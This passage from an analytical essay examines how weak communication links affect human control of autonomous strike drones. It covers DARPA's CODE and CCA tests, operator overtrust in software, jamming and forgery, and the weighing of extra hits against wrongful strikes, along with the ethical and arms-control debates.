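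Sending less data also means that software selects what the operator sees. Ghashghai calculated that a radar producing a 37-megapixel image every 30 seconds needs about 10 million bits a second. Software could cut that rate sharply by sending only a few small areas that probably contain a target. The operator can then reject a bad suggestion, but can't notice a bus just outside the picture or a better target that the software missed.

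### What the person decides, and what happens on silence

Designers can use a thin link in at least five ways.

| Design | What travels over the link | What the person decides | If nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The drone sends a picture or short report, and the operator answers | Whether to strike this object | No strike |
| Veto | The drone sends a picture and a deadline, and the operator may object | Whether to stop this strike | The drone strikes |
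| Advance list or area | Nothing, or short corrections to the list | Before launch, which objects or what type of object in which area | The drone works from the list it has |
| Permission signal | Headquarters sends a short signal at regular intervals | Whether the mission may continue | The drone stands down after a set time |
| Abort broadcast | Headquarters sends an order to stop when it wants one | Whether to cancel the attack or the whole mission | The drone continues |

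When approval is required, a drone that finds something that looks like a truck sends the operator a cropped image with the time and position. It then circles and keeps tracking the object. The operator answers yes, no or "look again", and the drone attacks only after a yes. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

The drone's picture has to reach the operator, and the operator's answer has to reach the drone. If each gets through 60% of the time, a single exchange succeeds 36% of the time. Five attempts would succeed 89% of the time if the failures were independent, though a jammer that stays on will make them fail together. Delay also matters, because a truck moving at ten metres a second travels 300 metres while an operator studies its picture for half a minute. Unless the drone has kept track of that truck, the approval may send it at a different one, so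 an approval should lapse when the tracker loses its object. A second picture just before the dive would show whether a bus had pulled up.

A veto uses the same messages, but the drone strikes if the operator doesn't object within, say, 30 seconds. It strikes whether the operator studied the picture and agreed, was busy with another drone, or never received anything. The weapon is operator-supervised only while the link works.

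The earlier example shows how much the default matters. It had 9 correct alarms and 10 wrong ones, and a careful operator rejected 9 of the wrong ones. Suppose the drones get one chance to exchange messages with the operator for each alarm.

| State of the link | Strikes with approval | Strikes with veto |
|---|---|---|
| Every exchange succeeds | 9 military, 1 civilian | 9 military, 1 civilian |
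| 36% of exchanges succeed | 3.2 military, 0.4 civilian | 9 military, 6.8 civilian |
| None succeeds | None | 9 military, 10 civilian |

The approval and veto designs give identical results in a demonstration with a good link. Under jamming, the approval design scores fewer hits, while the veto design scores just as many but loses the operator's protection.

A target list written before launch works without any link, but how much a person decides depends on how specific the entries are. Someone who lists "the radar at this position" has chosen the target, while an entry such as "any truck on this road" leaves the choice to the software. A weak or intermittent link allows corrections after launch. If reconnaissance finds refugees on one stretch of the road, headquarters can send a message deleting that stretch, but a drone that doesn't receive it will keep searching there.

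With a permission signal, headquarters confirms every few minutes that the mission is still on. Nobody there has seen the target, so headquarters controls the mission but not the choice of target. The main advantage is that headquarters can end the mission after a truce by ceasing to transmit, which no jammer can prevent. An enemy can also end the mission by jamming the signal, but patchy jamming should rarely do so. If the drone listens once a minute, hears the signal 60% of the time and stands down after ten minutes without it, the chance of missing ten signals in a row is about one in 10,000. Continuous jamming is harder to survive. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cross the 60-kilometre belt along the Russian border, so its owner would have to allow more than 20 minutes of silence and accept that strikes could continue for that long after a truce.

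An abort broadcast can't stop a drone that misses the order, but it can work over a very poor link if the flight is long. If headquarters repeats the order every minute and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a drone has a 95% chance of hearing it within an hour. A drone with one minute left to fly has a 5% chance.

### DARPA's CODE programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about four years on the problem in a programme named Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes a design in which one person would command six or more aircraft. The aircraft would recommend actions, and the person would approve them, reject them or tell the team to collect more data. The specification assumed a poor link. Scharre, quoted in Atherton's *To understand autonomous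 weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018), said developers should count on no more than 50,000 bits a second back to the commander, about the speed of a 1990s modem. He thought this might carry a snapshot every other second. If six aircraft shared the link, the commander would get one picture from each every 12 seconds.

By 2016, approval had become optional. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes an interface on which the commander could circle some aircraft on a screen, name them Group 1 and tell them to search an area. The software divided up the search and gave the group's earlier tasks to the remaining aircraft. Depending on rules set before the mission, it then either carried out the new plan at once or waited for approval. The interface suits a low-bandwidth link because "Group 1 search this area"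 takes very few bits to send, but how much control the commander keeps depends on those rules.

In the programme's second phase, Tigershark drones flew at China Lake in California with CODE software controlling their direction, altitude, speed and sensors, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). Later that year, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft flew for three weeks at Yuma in Arizona, at first under a commander's supervision. When the testers degraded or cut communications, the aircraft continued "without live human direction", according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). They searched for and engaged simulated targets, including "pop-up" targets that were not in the original plan.

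The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real and up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs, with satellite navigation also unavailable. DARPA (2019) explained that a drone that lost contact used to revert to its last programmed mission, whereas a CODE team could adapt to targets as they appeared. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so in a real attack the commander would have much less time to look at a picture.

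The tests are therefore evidence that one person can direct several aircraft with few messages, and that the aircraft can carry on without any. But they don't show that a weak link keeps a human in control of targets, because when the link failed in the 2018 tests, the aircraft engaged pop-up targets that no person had chosen. A military could have set the rules differently. DARPA's announcements also leave out how many targets were wrong, how many pictures reached the commander in time and how many recommendations the commander rejected, figures that would show how useful the supervision was.

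### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The closest successors to CODE in 2025 and 2026 are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. Turkey's Kizilelma and the Australian-developed MQ-28A both shot down aerial targets with missiles within ten days of each other in late 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight*. The US Air Force is developing its own, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and asked for $2.37 billion for the programme in fiscal 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*).

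In July 2026 one of these aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an unarmed missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reported that software found the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course, and that the only human intervention was a fire order from a supervisor on the ground. That order is the simplest form of approval. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapon release after senior review, so New Atlas overstates the rule when it says US protocol forbids it.

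For this programme, however, the Air Force itself has promised human control. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a release from the military's media service, states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator keeps command and control "at all times". No radio link can guarantee contact at all times, so the Air Force can keep this promise under jamming only if an aircraft that loses contact holds its fire, which the release doesn't specify.

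Two trials tested brief commands. In May 2026 a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to send manoeuvres and new coordinates to an airborne MQ-20 drone over a beyond-line-of-sight link (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*). In October an F-22 pilot in flight gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The pilot controlled only one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose the tasks (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November the second American design, the YFQ-42A, fired its first missile at a digital target, and both aircraft were due to join an exercise in December (Indian Defense News, 2026, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History*).

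Commands of this kind can work over a low-bandwidth link, and a fighter's signal is also stronger because the fighter is close to the drone. If the fighter is ten kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 50 kilometres away, the fighter's signal arrives 25 times stronger than that of an equally powerful jammer. But none of these accounts mentions jamming during a test, so the trials don't show how much control a pilot would keep if the link were jammed. The pilot in the October trial also directed only one drone, whereas an air force that wants large numbers of them will presumably ask each pilot to direct several.

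### Judging a target from a snapshot

A weak link keeps a human in control only if the operator can make a real judgement from the information it carries. A still picture doesn't show whether a truck is moving or who climbs out of it, and a software label such as "military truck, 92%" gives the operator a suggested answer along with the picture.

People easily give way to a machine's suggestions, at least in the laboratory. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding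 whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance, when the robot disagreed. Participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to reverse it. This is worrying for a weak communications link, because a small, delayed picture gives an operator good reason to be unsure.

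If operators handling the 19 alarms behaved like the study's participants, the human check would lose most of its value. An operator who would have rejected nine of the ten wrong alarms, but deferred to the software on 58% of those nine, would approve about six wrong strikes instead of one. The 58% rate is probably too high for this case, because participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that they did not model real military procedures. The task tested memory as much as recognition, and trained operators who know how often their software fails might resist it better. But the Patriot operator who accepted the software's wrong classification in 2003 was trained, and lives were at stake.

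If the software recognised trucks better than the operator could from the same small picture, deferring to it would reduce errors. But the operator would then add little, and an army could not fairly count each approval as an independent check.

Approving targets is even harder when the operator has little time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on the uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters, describes a plausible but hypothetical case in which a pilot has to pick from a list of targets mid-fight and overlooks a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly listed as a threat. The paper argues that pilots may lack time to deliberate and may trust the software too much. No published experiment appears to have tested how well people judge real targets from still images that arrive late, or how their accuracy changes as they supervise more weapons.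 An army could run one cheaply by replaying recorded drone footage as stills, with varying delays and some deliberately wrong labels, and counting how many errors operators caught.

### Detection, forgery and jamming that stops everything

A drone that needs a human's approval has to transmit, and an enemy can detect the transmission. Ghashghai found that enemy receivers could become able to detect an aircraft's link from more than 100 kilometres away at around a million bits a second, if its antenna radiated enough power towards them. A lower data rate also makes the link harder to detect, but the 40 dB gained by slowing down has to be shared between avoiding detection and resisting jamming. The drone can transmit at full power and use the whole gain to resist jamming, or transmit with 10,000 times less power, so that a listener must be about 100 times closer. An even split would force both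 the jammer and the listener to come ten times closer.

Short messages are also harder to detect. In one of Ghashghai's examples, cutting a transmission from ten seconds to ten milliseconds meant that the enemy needed a signal about 30 times stronger to detect it. A drone that sends a few pictures an hour transmits for only seconds, while one with live video transmits the whole time. With a permission signal or an abort broadcast, the drone only receives. The objection therefore applies mainly to approval and veto, and matters more for an aircraft that must stay hidden than for a $500 drone that the enemy can probably already hear.

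Forged commands are more dangerous in designs that require approval to strike, because a forged approval could send the weapon into a house, whereas a forged order to stop only wastes it. Digital signatures protect against both, but they take time to send on a very slow link. A common type is 512 bits long and takes about 2.6 seconds to send at 200 bits a second, longer than the order itself. An approval also needs to identify the picture it answers. Otherwise an enemy could replay a genuine approval when the drone requests permission to strike another truck.

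Some jamming will block even the slowest message. In the example with the 100-watt jammer, the operator's answer fails in the last 900 metres, and with 100 times the power it would fail from five kilometres out. Hills and buildings can also block slow signals. Ghashghai accepted that no technique makes a link immune to interference and aimed only to make interference harder and costlier for the enemy. Designers should therefore expect the link to fail at times, and they have to decide in advance what the drone will do when it does.

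### Strike or stand down

If the drone strikes when it receives no message, heavy enemy jamming turns it into the autonomous weapon that critics object to, and the operator's approval matters only where jamming is light. If the drone instead holds its fire, the weak link is a middle path that lets the army attack in many places where live video fails, but not where even short messages fail.

A drone that loses its link can be programmed to hold its fire unless it is finishing an attack on a target that a person has already approved. This rule limits the drone little in the last 900 metres, because the operator has seen the target and the dive is short. It limits the drone much more where a large jammer cuts the link kilometres before the drone finds anything. Supporters of machine selection can fairly reply that they want it most in those places. But a link of 2,000 bits a second makes those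 places smaller, so an army should find out how much of the front they cover before deciding it needs a weapon that chooses its own targets.

The cautious rule rewards the enemy for jamming, which adds to a unit's temptation to change the setting. In software like CODE's, the setting is a mission rule that somebody enters before take-off. An inspector could switch off the link during a test and see whether the drone fired, but would learn only which rule was set for that test.

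## How should the gains be weighed against the costs?

An army whose drones strike when they have no communications link will get more hits than one whose drones hold their fire, but it will also make more mistakes. People who agree on how large both effects are can still disagree about whether the extra hits are worth the extra mistakes, because they count different gains and costs.

### Three ways to count the same mistakes

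In the earlier example of heavy jamming, remotely controlled drones hit 20% of the time and drones that can finish an attack alone hit 44%. Suppose that 1% of the remotely controlled drones and 2% of the autonomous ones strike something they shouldn't, such as a farmer's truck. All four figures are illustrative. The 44% rests on the generous assumption that software choosing its own targets does as well as software homing on a marked one.

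Autonomy doubles the number of wrongful strikes per launch but slightly reduces the number per target destroyed. Remotely controlled drones make 1 wrongful strike for every 20 hits, or 5 per hundred, while autonomous drones make 2 for every 44, or about 4.5 per hundred. The total number of wrongful strikes depends on how many drones the army launches once its drones work better.

| The army's choice | Launches | Targets destroyed | Wrongful strikes |
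|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control only | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Autonomy, same number of targets | 455 | 200 | 9 |
| Autonomy, same number of launches | 1,000 | 440 | 20 |
| Autonomy, twice as many launches | 2,000 | 880 | 40 |

An army that has to destroy 200 known vehicles and then stops is in the second row, and autonomy leads it to make one fewer wrongful strike. An army on a long front, where new trucks arrive every day, is more likely to be in the third or fourth row. The total number of wrongful strikes falls only if the army launches fewer than half as many drones as before, which seems unlikely when each drone has become more useful.

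The advantage per target would also disappear if the wrongful rate were 2.2% instead of 2%, because 2.2 is 5% of 44. To measure the rate to within 0.2 percentage points, an army would need to know the outcome of about 19,000 launches, and it often won't know what a drone hit after losing contact. A claim that autonomy harms fewer civilians per target could therefore be wrong without anyone being able to show it.

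If the number of launches stays the same, the army gains 24 extra hits for each extra wrongful strike. A commander might accept that ratio if the hits were on ammunition trucks and the mistakes were on empty cars, but few would if the mistakes were on buses. Sparrow objects to making any such trade. In his example, a commander can't justify deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. Honest accidents are different, but a commander who knows the 2% rate and launches 50 drones should expect one wrongful strike. Whether that strike is an accident or negligence depends on what else the commander could have done.

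Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, warned that autonomous weapons might cause fewer casualties in each conflict but more overall, because governments would find it easier to use force. He argued that if the public won't support sending soldiers, the real alternative to sending machines may be not attacking at all. One objection is that this argument would apply to every weapon that reduces casualties. Heyns replied that a war in which one side runs no risk is different in kind. His worry applies more to a powerful state striking distant enemies than to Ukraine, where both armies are already fighting and losing soldiers.

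Perhaps the people at risk should decide which count matters. Sparrow discusses a claim by the writer Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to offensives by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow thinks this preference is rational but close to coerced, because the civilians never agreed to either danger. The preference is still useful evidence about which danger is worse.

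### Five cases

A single ratio hides large differences between settings. The entries below are rough judgements, and the flight times are approximate.

| Weapon and setting | Jamming | Civilians nearby | Can software recognise the target? | Time in flight | A serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile on the open sea | Likely near the target | Few outside shipping lanes | Usually | 20 minutes for 300 km | A merchant ship sinks |
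| Munition that hunts radars | Heavy | Depends on where the radar stands | Yes, by its signal | Up to 9 hours | It hits a friendly radar |
| Drone seeking vehicles on an emptied front | Heavy | Few, if people have left | Tanks yes, vans no | Up to an hour | It kills people in a car |
| Drone seeking people in a town | Heavy, and walls block signals | Many | No | Up to an hour | It kills a civilian, perhaps on most flights |
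| Long-range strike in a crisis | Heavy near the border | Varies | Fixed sites yes, vehicles less so | Over 5 hours for 1,000 km | A war starts or spreads |

Jamming is a problem in all five cases, so the need to work without a link hardly helps to choose between them, and the other columns matter more.

At sea, the main difficulty is that targets move. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. A warship at 30 knots can travel about 18 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,000 square kilometres. In mid-ocean the missile may find only one ship there, but in a shipping lane it may find a tanker first. Sparrow grants that warships mostly look different from merchant ships to radar and infrared sensors, though less reliably than tanks differ from cars. He adds that a crippled warship, whose whole crew is struggling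 to keep it afloat, may look the same as one that can still fight, and that neutral navies use the same waters. The case for autonomy is good if recent reconnaissance shows that the area is clear.

Weapons that hunt radars have the most recognisable target. Sparrow lists attacks on air defences among the tasks where telling military from civilian systems is relatively easy. But a radar signal doesn't show what stands next to the antenna, and the surroundings can change a lot in nine hours. If reconnaissance had already found the area where the radar was operating, an owner could set the timer to one hour and keep much of the benefit.

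On the emptied front, the balance of gains and costs depends on how many civilians have left. In the earlier example, a program searched among 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, and only 48% of its alarms were correct. If an evacuation removed half of the civilian vehicles, that share would rise to about 65%. If it removed 95% of them, the share would be about 95%. Sparrow calls it controversial to rely on warning civilians to leave. Those who stay may be old, ill or without a car, and they keep their legal protection. This is probably the hardest of the five cases to judge, because the military gain is large and a commander can limit the danger to civilians but not remove it.

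The case is weakest for the drone that seeks people in a town. Its software would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and even a correctly identified rifle would not prove that a man is a fighter, because in some places civilian men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A badly wounded soldier on the ground can also look like one lying in ambush. Sparrow thought in 2016 that such problems were unlikely to be solved in towns for the foreseeable future. Cameras have improved since then, but this helps more with telling a rifle from an umbrella than with recognising a wounded soldier. The drone would be the lesser harm only if the army would otherwise shell the town.

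A long-range strike in a crisis usually needs machine selection only for moving targets, such as missile launchers, because people can choose airfields and depots in advance. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, warned that machines might start or escalate a conflict when political leaders had not judged force to be appropriate. No government would accept a wider war in exchange for destroying 24 trucks. The weapons are also expensive enough to justify a receiver for a slow recall signal, so giving up control brings little gain in the case where a mistake would do the most harm.

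Heyns thought autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some situations, for instance if they only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, and fail in others. He put the burden of proof on those who want to use them. If armies accepted that burden, radar-hunting weapons would come closest to meeting it, although they lack published error rates.

### If the enemy does it, must we?

Many supporters would say that armies can't risk choosing case by case. Before most of these weapons existed, *Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argued that weapons that wait for a person would be at a substantial disadvantage against weapons that don't, so once one country had the latter, every country would have a powerful incentive to get them. Al Carns, the British minister, made much the same argument in 2026. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a theoretical paper on failures of cooperation, applies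 it to Ukraine, arguing that drones on one side immediately forced the other to match them and that no authority could enforce restraint during the fighting.

Armies face real pressure to adopt autonomy, but the advantage it gives may not last. Suppose two armies each launch 1,000 drones a month, with the hit rates used above. If neither has autonomy, each loses 200 targets. If only one has it, that army loses 200 and destroys 440. Once both have it, each loses 440, and together they make 40 wrongful strikes a month instead of 20. Each army had a good reason to adopt autonomy whatever the other did, yet both end up worse off than if neither had.

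Real armies differ more than the two in the example. One that is short of pilots gains more from autonomy, and a lead of a few months in fielding these weapons might decide a battle. Heyns expected any such lead to be temporary, since other states, with varying respect for the law, would buy or build the weapons, and armed groups might obtain them too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds that competition pushes armies to cut corners on testing and oversight. An army that fielded an untested search mode to keep up might therefore have a higher wrongful rate than the example's 2%.

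Restraint also gives up less than the full 24 points between 20% and 44%, because an army that refuses machine selection can still use terminal homing. In the earlier calculation, homing alone reached a hit rate of 36% when most of the jamming came after the operator had marked a target, and 24% when most of it came before. If every drone costs $570, destroying 100 targets costs about $130,000 at a hit rate of 44%, $158,000 at 36% and $238,000 at 24%. The extra $28,000 or $108,000 is small compared with the price of one tank. These figures leave out the use of scarce pilots and the soldiers who die because a truck got through. Cables and slow links would reduce the loss further where they work.

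"The enemy does it" is also a poor argument for some uses. Under the First Additional Protocol, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians, so a state may not hunt people in towns because its enemy does. The argument also supports an agreement as much as a race, since limits that bind both sides remove the disadvantage of holding back. Ukraine, which has as strong a reason as any state to fear falling behind, was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol in Geneva in November, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This doesn't mean that Ukraine would hold back alone.

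An agreement to limit these weapons would have to hold even when states suspect each other of cheating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours arms control but expects verification to be harder than for biological weapons, whose 1972 treaty still has no formal inspection system. Software is intangible and changes quickly, and its military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is mainly about a race to build superintelligent AI, argues that inspectors checking that an army isn't using one weapon may learn which weapons it is using, and that a state might prefer an arms race to that exposure. With drones, inspectors given a copy of the recognition program would have what an enemy needs to design patterns that fool it.

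At least some limits on these weapons can be verified, although *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that verification of AI limits is fundamentally impossible. An inspector can see how much fuel a drone carries, and so how long it can fly, or that a munition has only a radar receiver and so can't hunt people. A promise that a camera drone will search for tanks but not infantry is much harder to check, because the difference is in the software. Evidence may emerge only after a strike, from wreckage or videos. No agreement limited autonomous drones when the war in Ukraine began, so the war doesn't show that agreed limits fail.

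The more a state could gain by cheating on an agreement, the more verification the agreement needs. If machine selection adds eight points to what homing already achieves, a secret violation changes little, and states might accept loose verification. If it adds 20, they will want much stricter verification.

Asaro rejected a stronger form of the competitive argument, the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. He wrote that inventions look inevitable only in hindsight, and that even the light bulb depended on many failed attempts and on the spread of electric utilities. Reports of autonomous strikes have since weakened his point about whether anyone would build the weapons, but it is still unclear how widely armies will use them or against what.

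### The objection to weighing at all

Some critics think these calculations miss the main question. Heyns called it "an overriding consideration" whether a machine may decide to kill at all. If it may not, no level of accuracy can justify the weapon. He thought that a person should make the decision and take responsibility for each life taken, even an enemy soldier's, and that handing the decision to a machine removes a moment of deliberation in which somebody might show mercy. Human Rights Watch argues that machines can't understand the value of a human life, and says in a report quoted by Common Dreams that the objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

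Asaro argues from human rights law that a person must judge each killing, or the death is arbitrary. He compares this to a trial, where the accused has a right to more than a correct verdict, because someone must hear the case and be able to question whether the rule fits it. If software ever distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than people do, he thinks armies should use it to advise people. This is a good answer to the argument that autonomous weapons would make fewer errors, as long as the link works. If the link fails before anyone has seen the target, the software can't advise anyone, and Asaro's principle requires the army to give up the attack.

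One reply is that accepted weapons don't meet this standard either. A soldier killed by a shell or a mine gets no individual consideration. Sparrow raised this difficulty himself in his later article, which tried to explain the wrong of autonomous weapons as a failure of respect. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates rarely knows who is there, and Sparrow conceded that launching an autonomous weapon might create the same relationship between killer and victim. He therefore appealed to convention. Armies may kill an enemy horribly but may not mutilate his body, because people commonly understand mutilation as disrespectful, and surveys suggested that many feel the same about killing by robot.

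Sparrow thought this was enough to justify a treaty but admitted that it made the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". A convention can change as people get used to the weapons. A response to Sparrow in the same journal called the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018) opposes relying on dignity alone, because other weapons also violate it and the concept is ambiguous. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether some autonomous weapons could show basic respect. A human decision doesn't guarantee respect either, as the operators who chased civilians near Kherson showed, but a court could punish those operators for their choice.

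Sparrow argued in 2007 that a weapon is unethical if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom to try for the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could choose wrongly, and they can't control a machine that learns from experience. The commander accepted a risk, as an officer firing artillery does, but the more the machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, if only because relatives are entitled to know who killed their family member and why.

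*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander can still be to blame, because nothing would have happened if he had not activated the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both Sparrow's argument and the related one that machines can't act for the right reasons, and finds nothing wrong with the weapons in principle. Sparrow later suspected that his argument needs a richer kind of autonomy than some weapons then in development would have. Today's drones seem to lack it too. A program that gives a truck a score of 0.74 has no reasons of its own, so the person who set its target profile, area and timer can plausibly be held responsible.

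The practical gap is harder to close. Under the rule Heyns described, a commander answers for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of the plan and did nothing. It is unclear what a commander should have known about a neural network that its makers can't fully explain. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before launch, splitting it among those involved, relying more on state responsibility, and requiring recordings that someone reviews after every lethal use. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly proposes directives that commanders issue in advance. A drone that explodes out of contact leaves no recording, but an army can keep records of the orders, software version and search limits. Those records would show who accepted which risk, though not why the drone hit a particular car.

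The dignity objection applies less to weapons that strike only objects, and hardly at all to a gun that shoots down unmanned drones. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people follows the same distinction. But tanks, warships and trucks usually have people in them, so a weapon aimed at an object often kills someone whom no person chose as a target. Asaro's definition covers any potentially lethal force, so it would rule out the vehicle-hunting drone as well as the one in the town. The responsibility objection applies whatever the weapon was meant to hit, because the family of a farmer killed in his truck is owed the same answer about who is responsible as the family of a man shot in the street.
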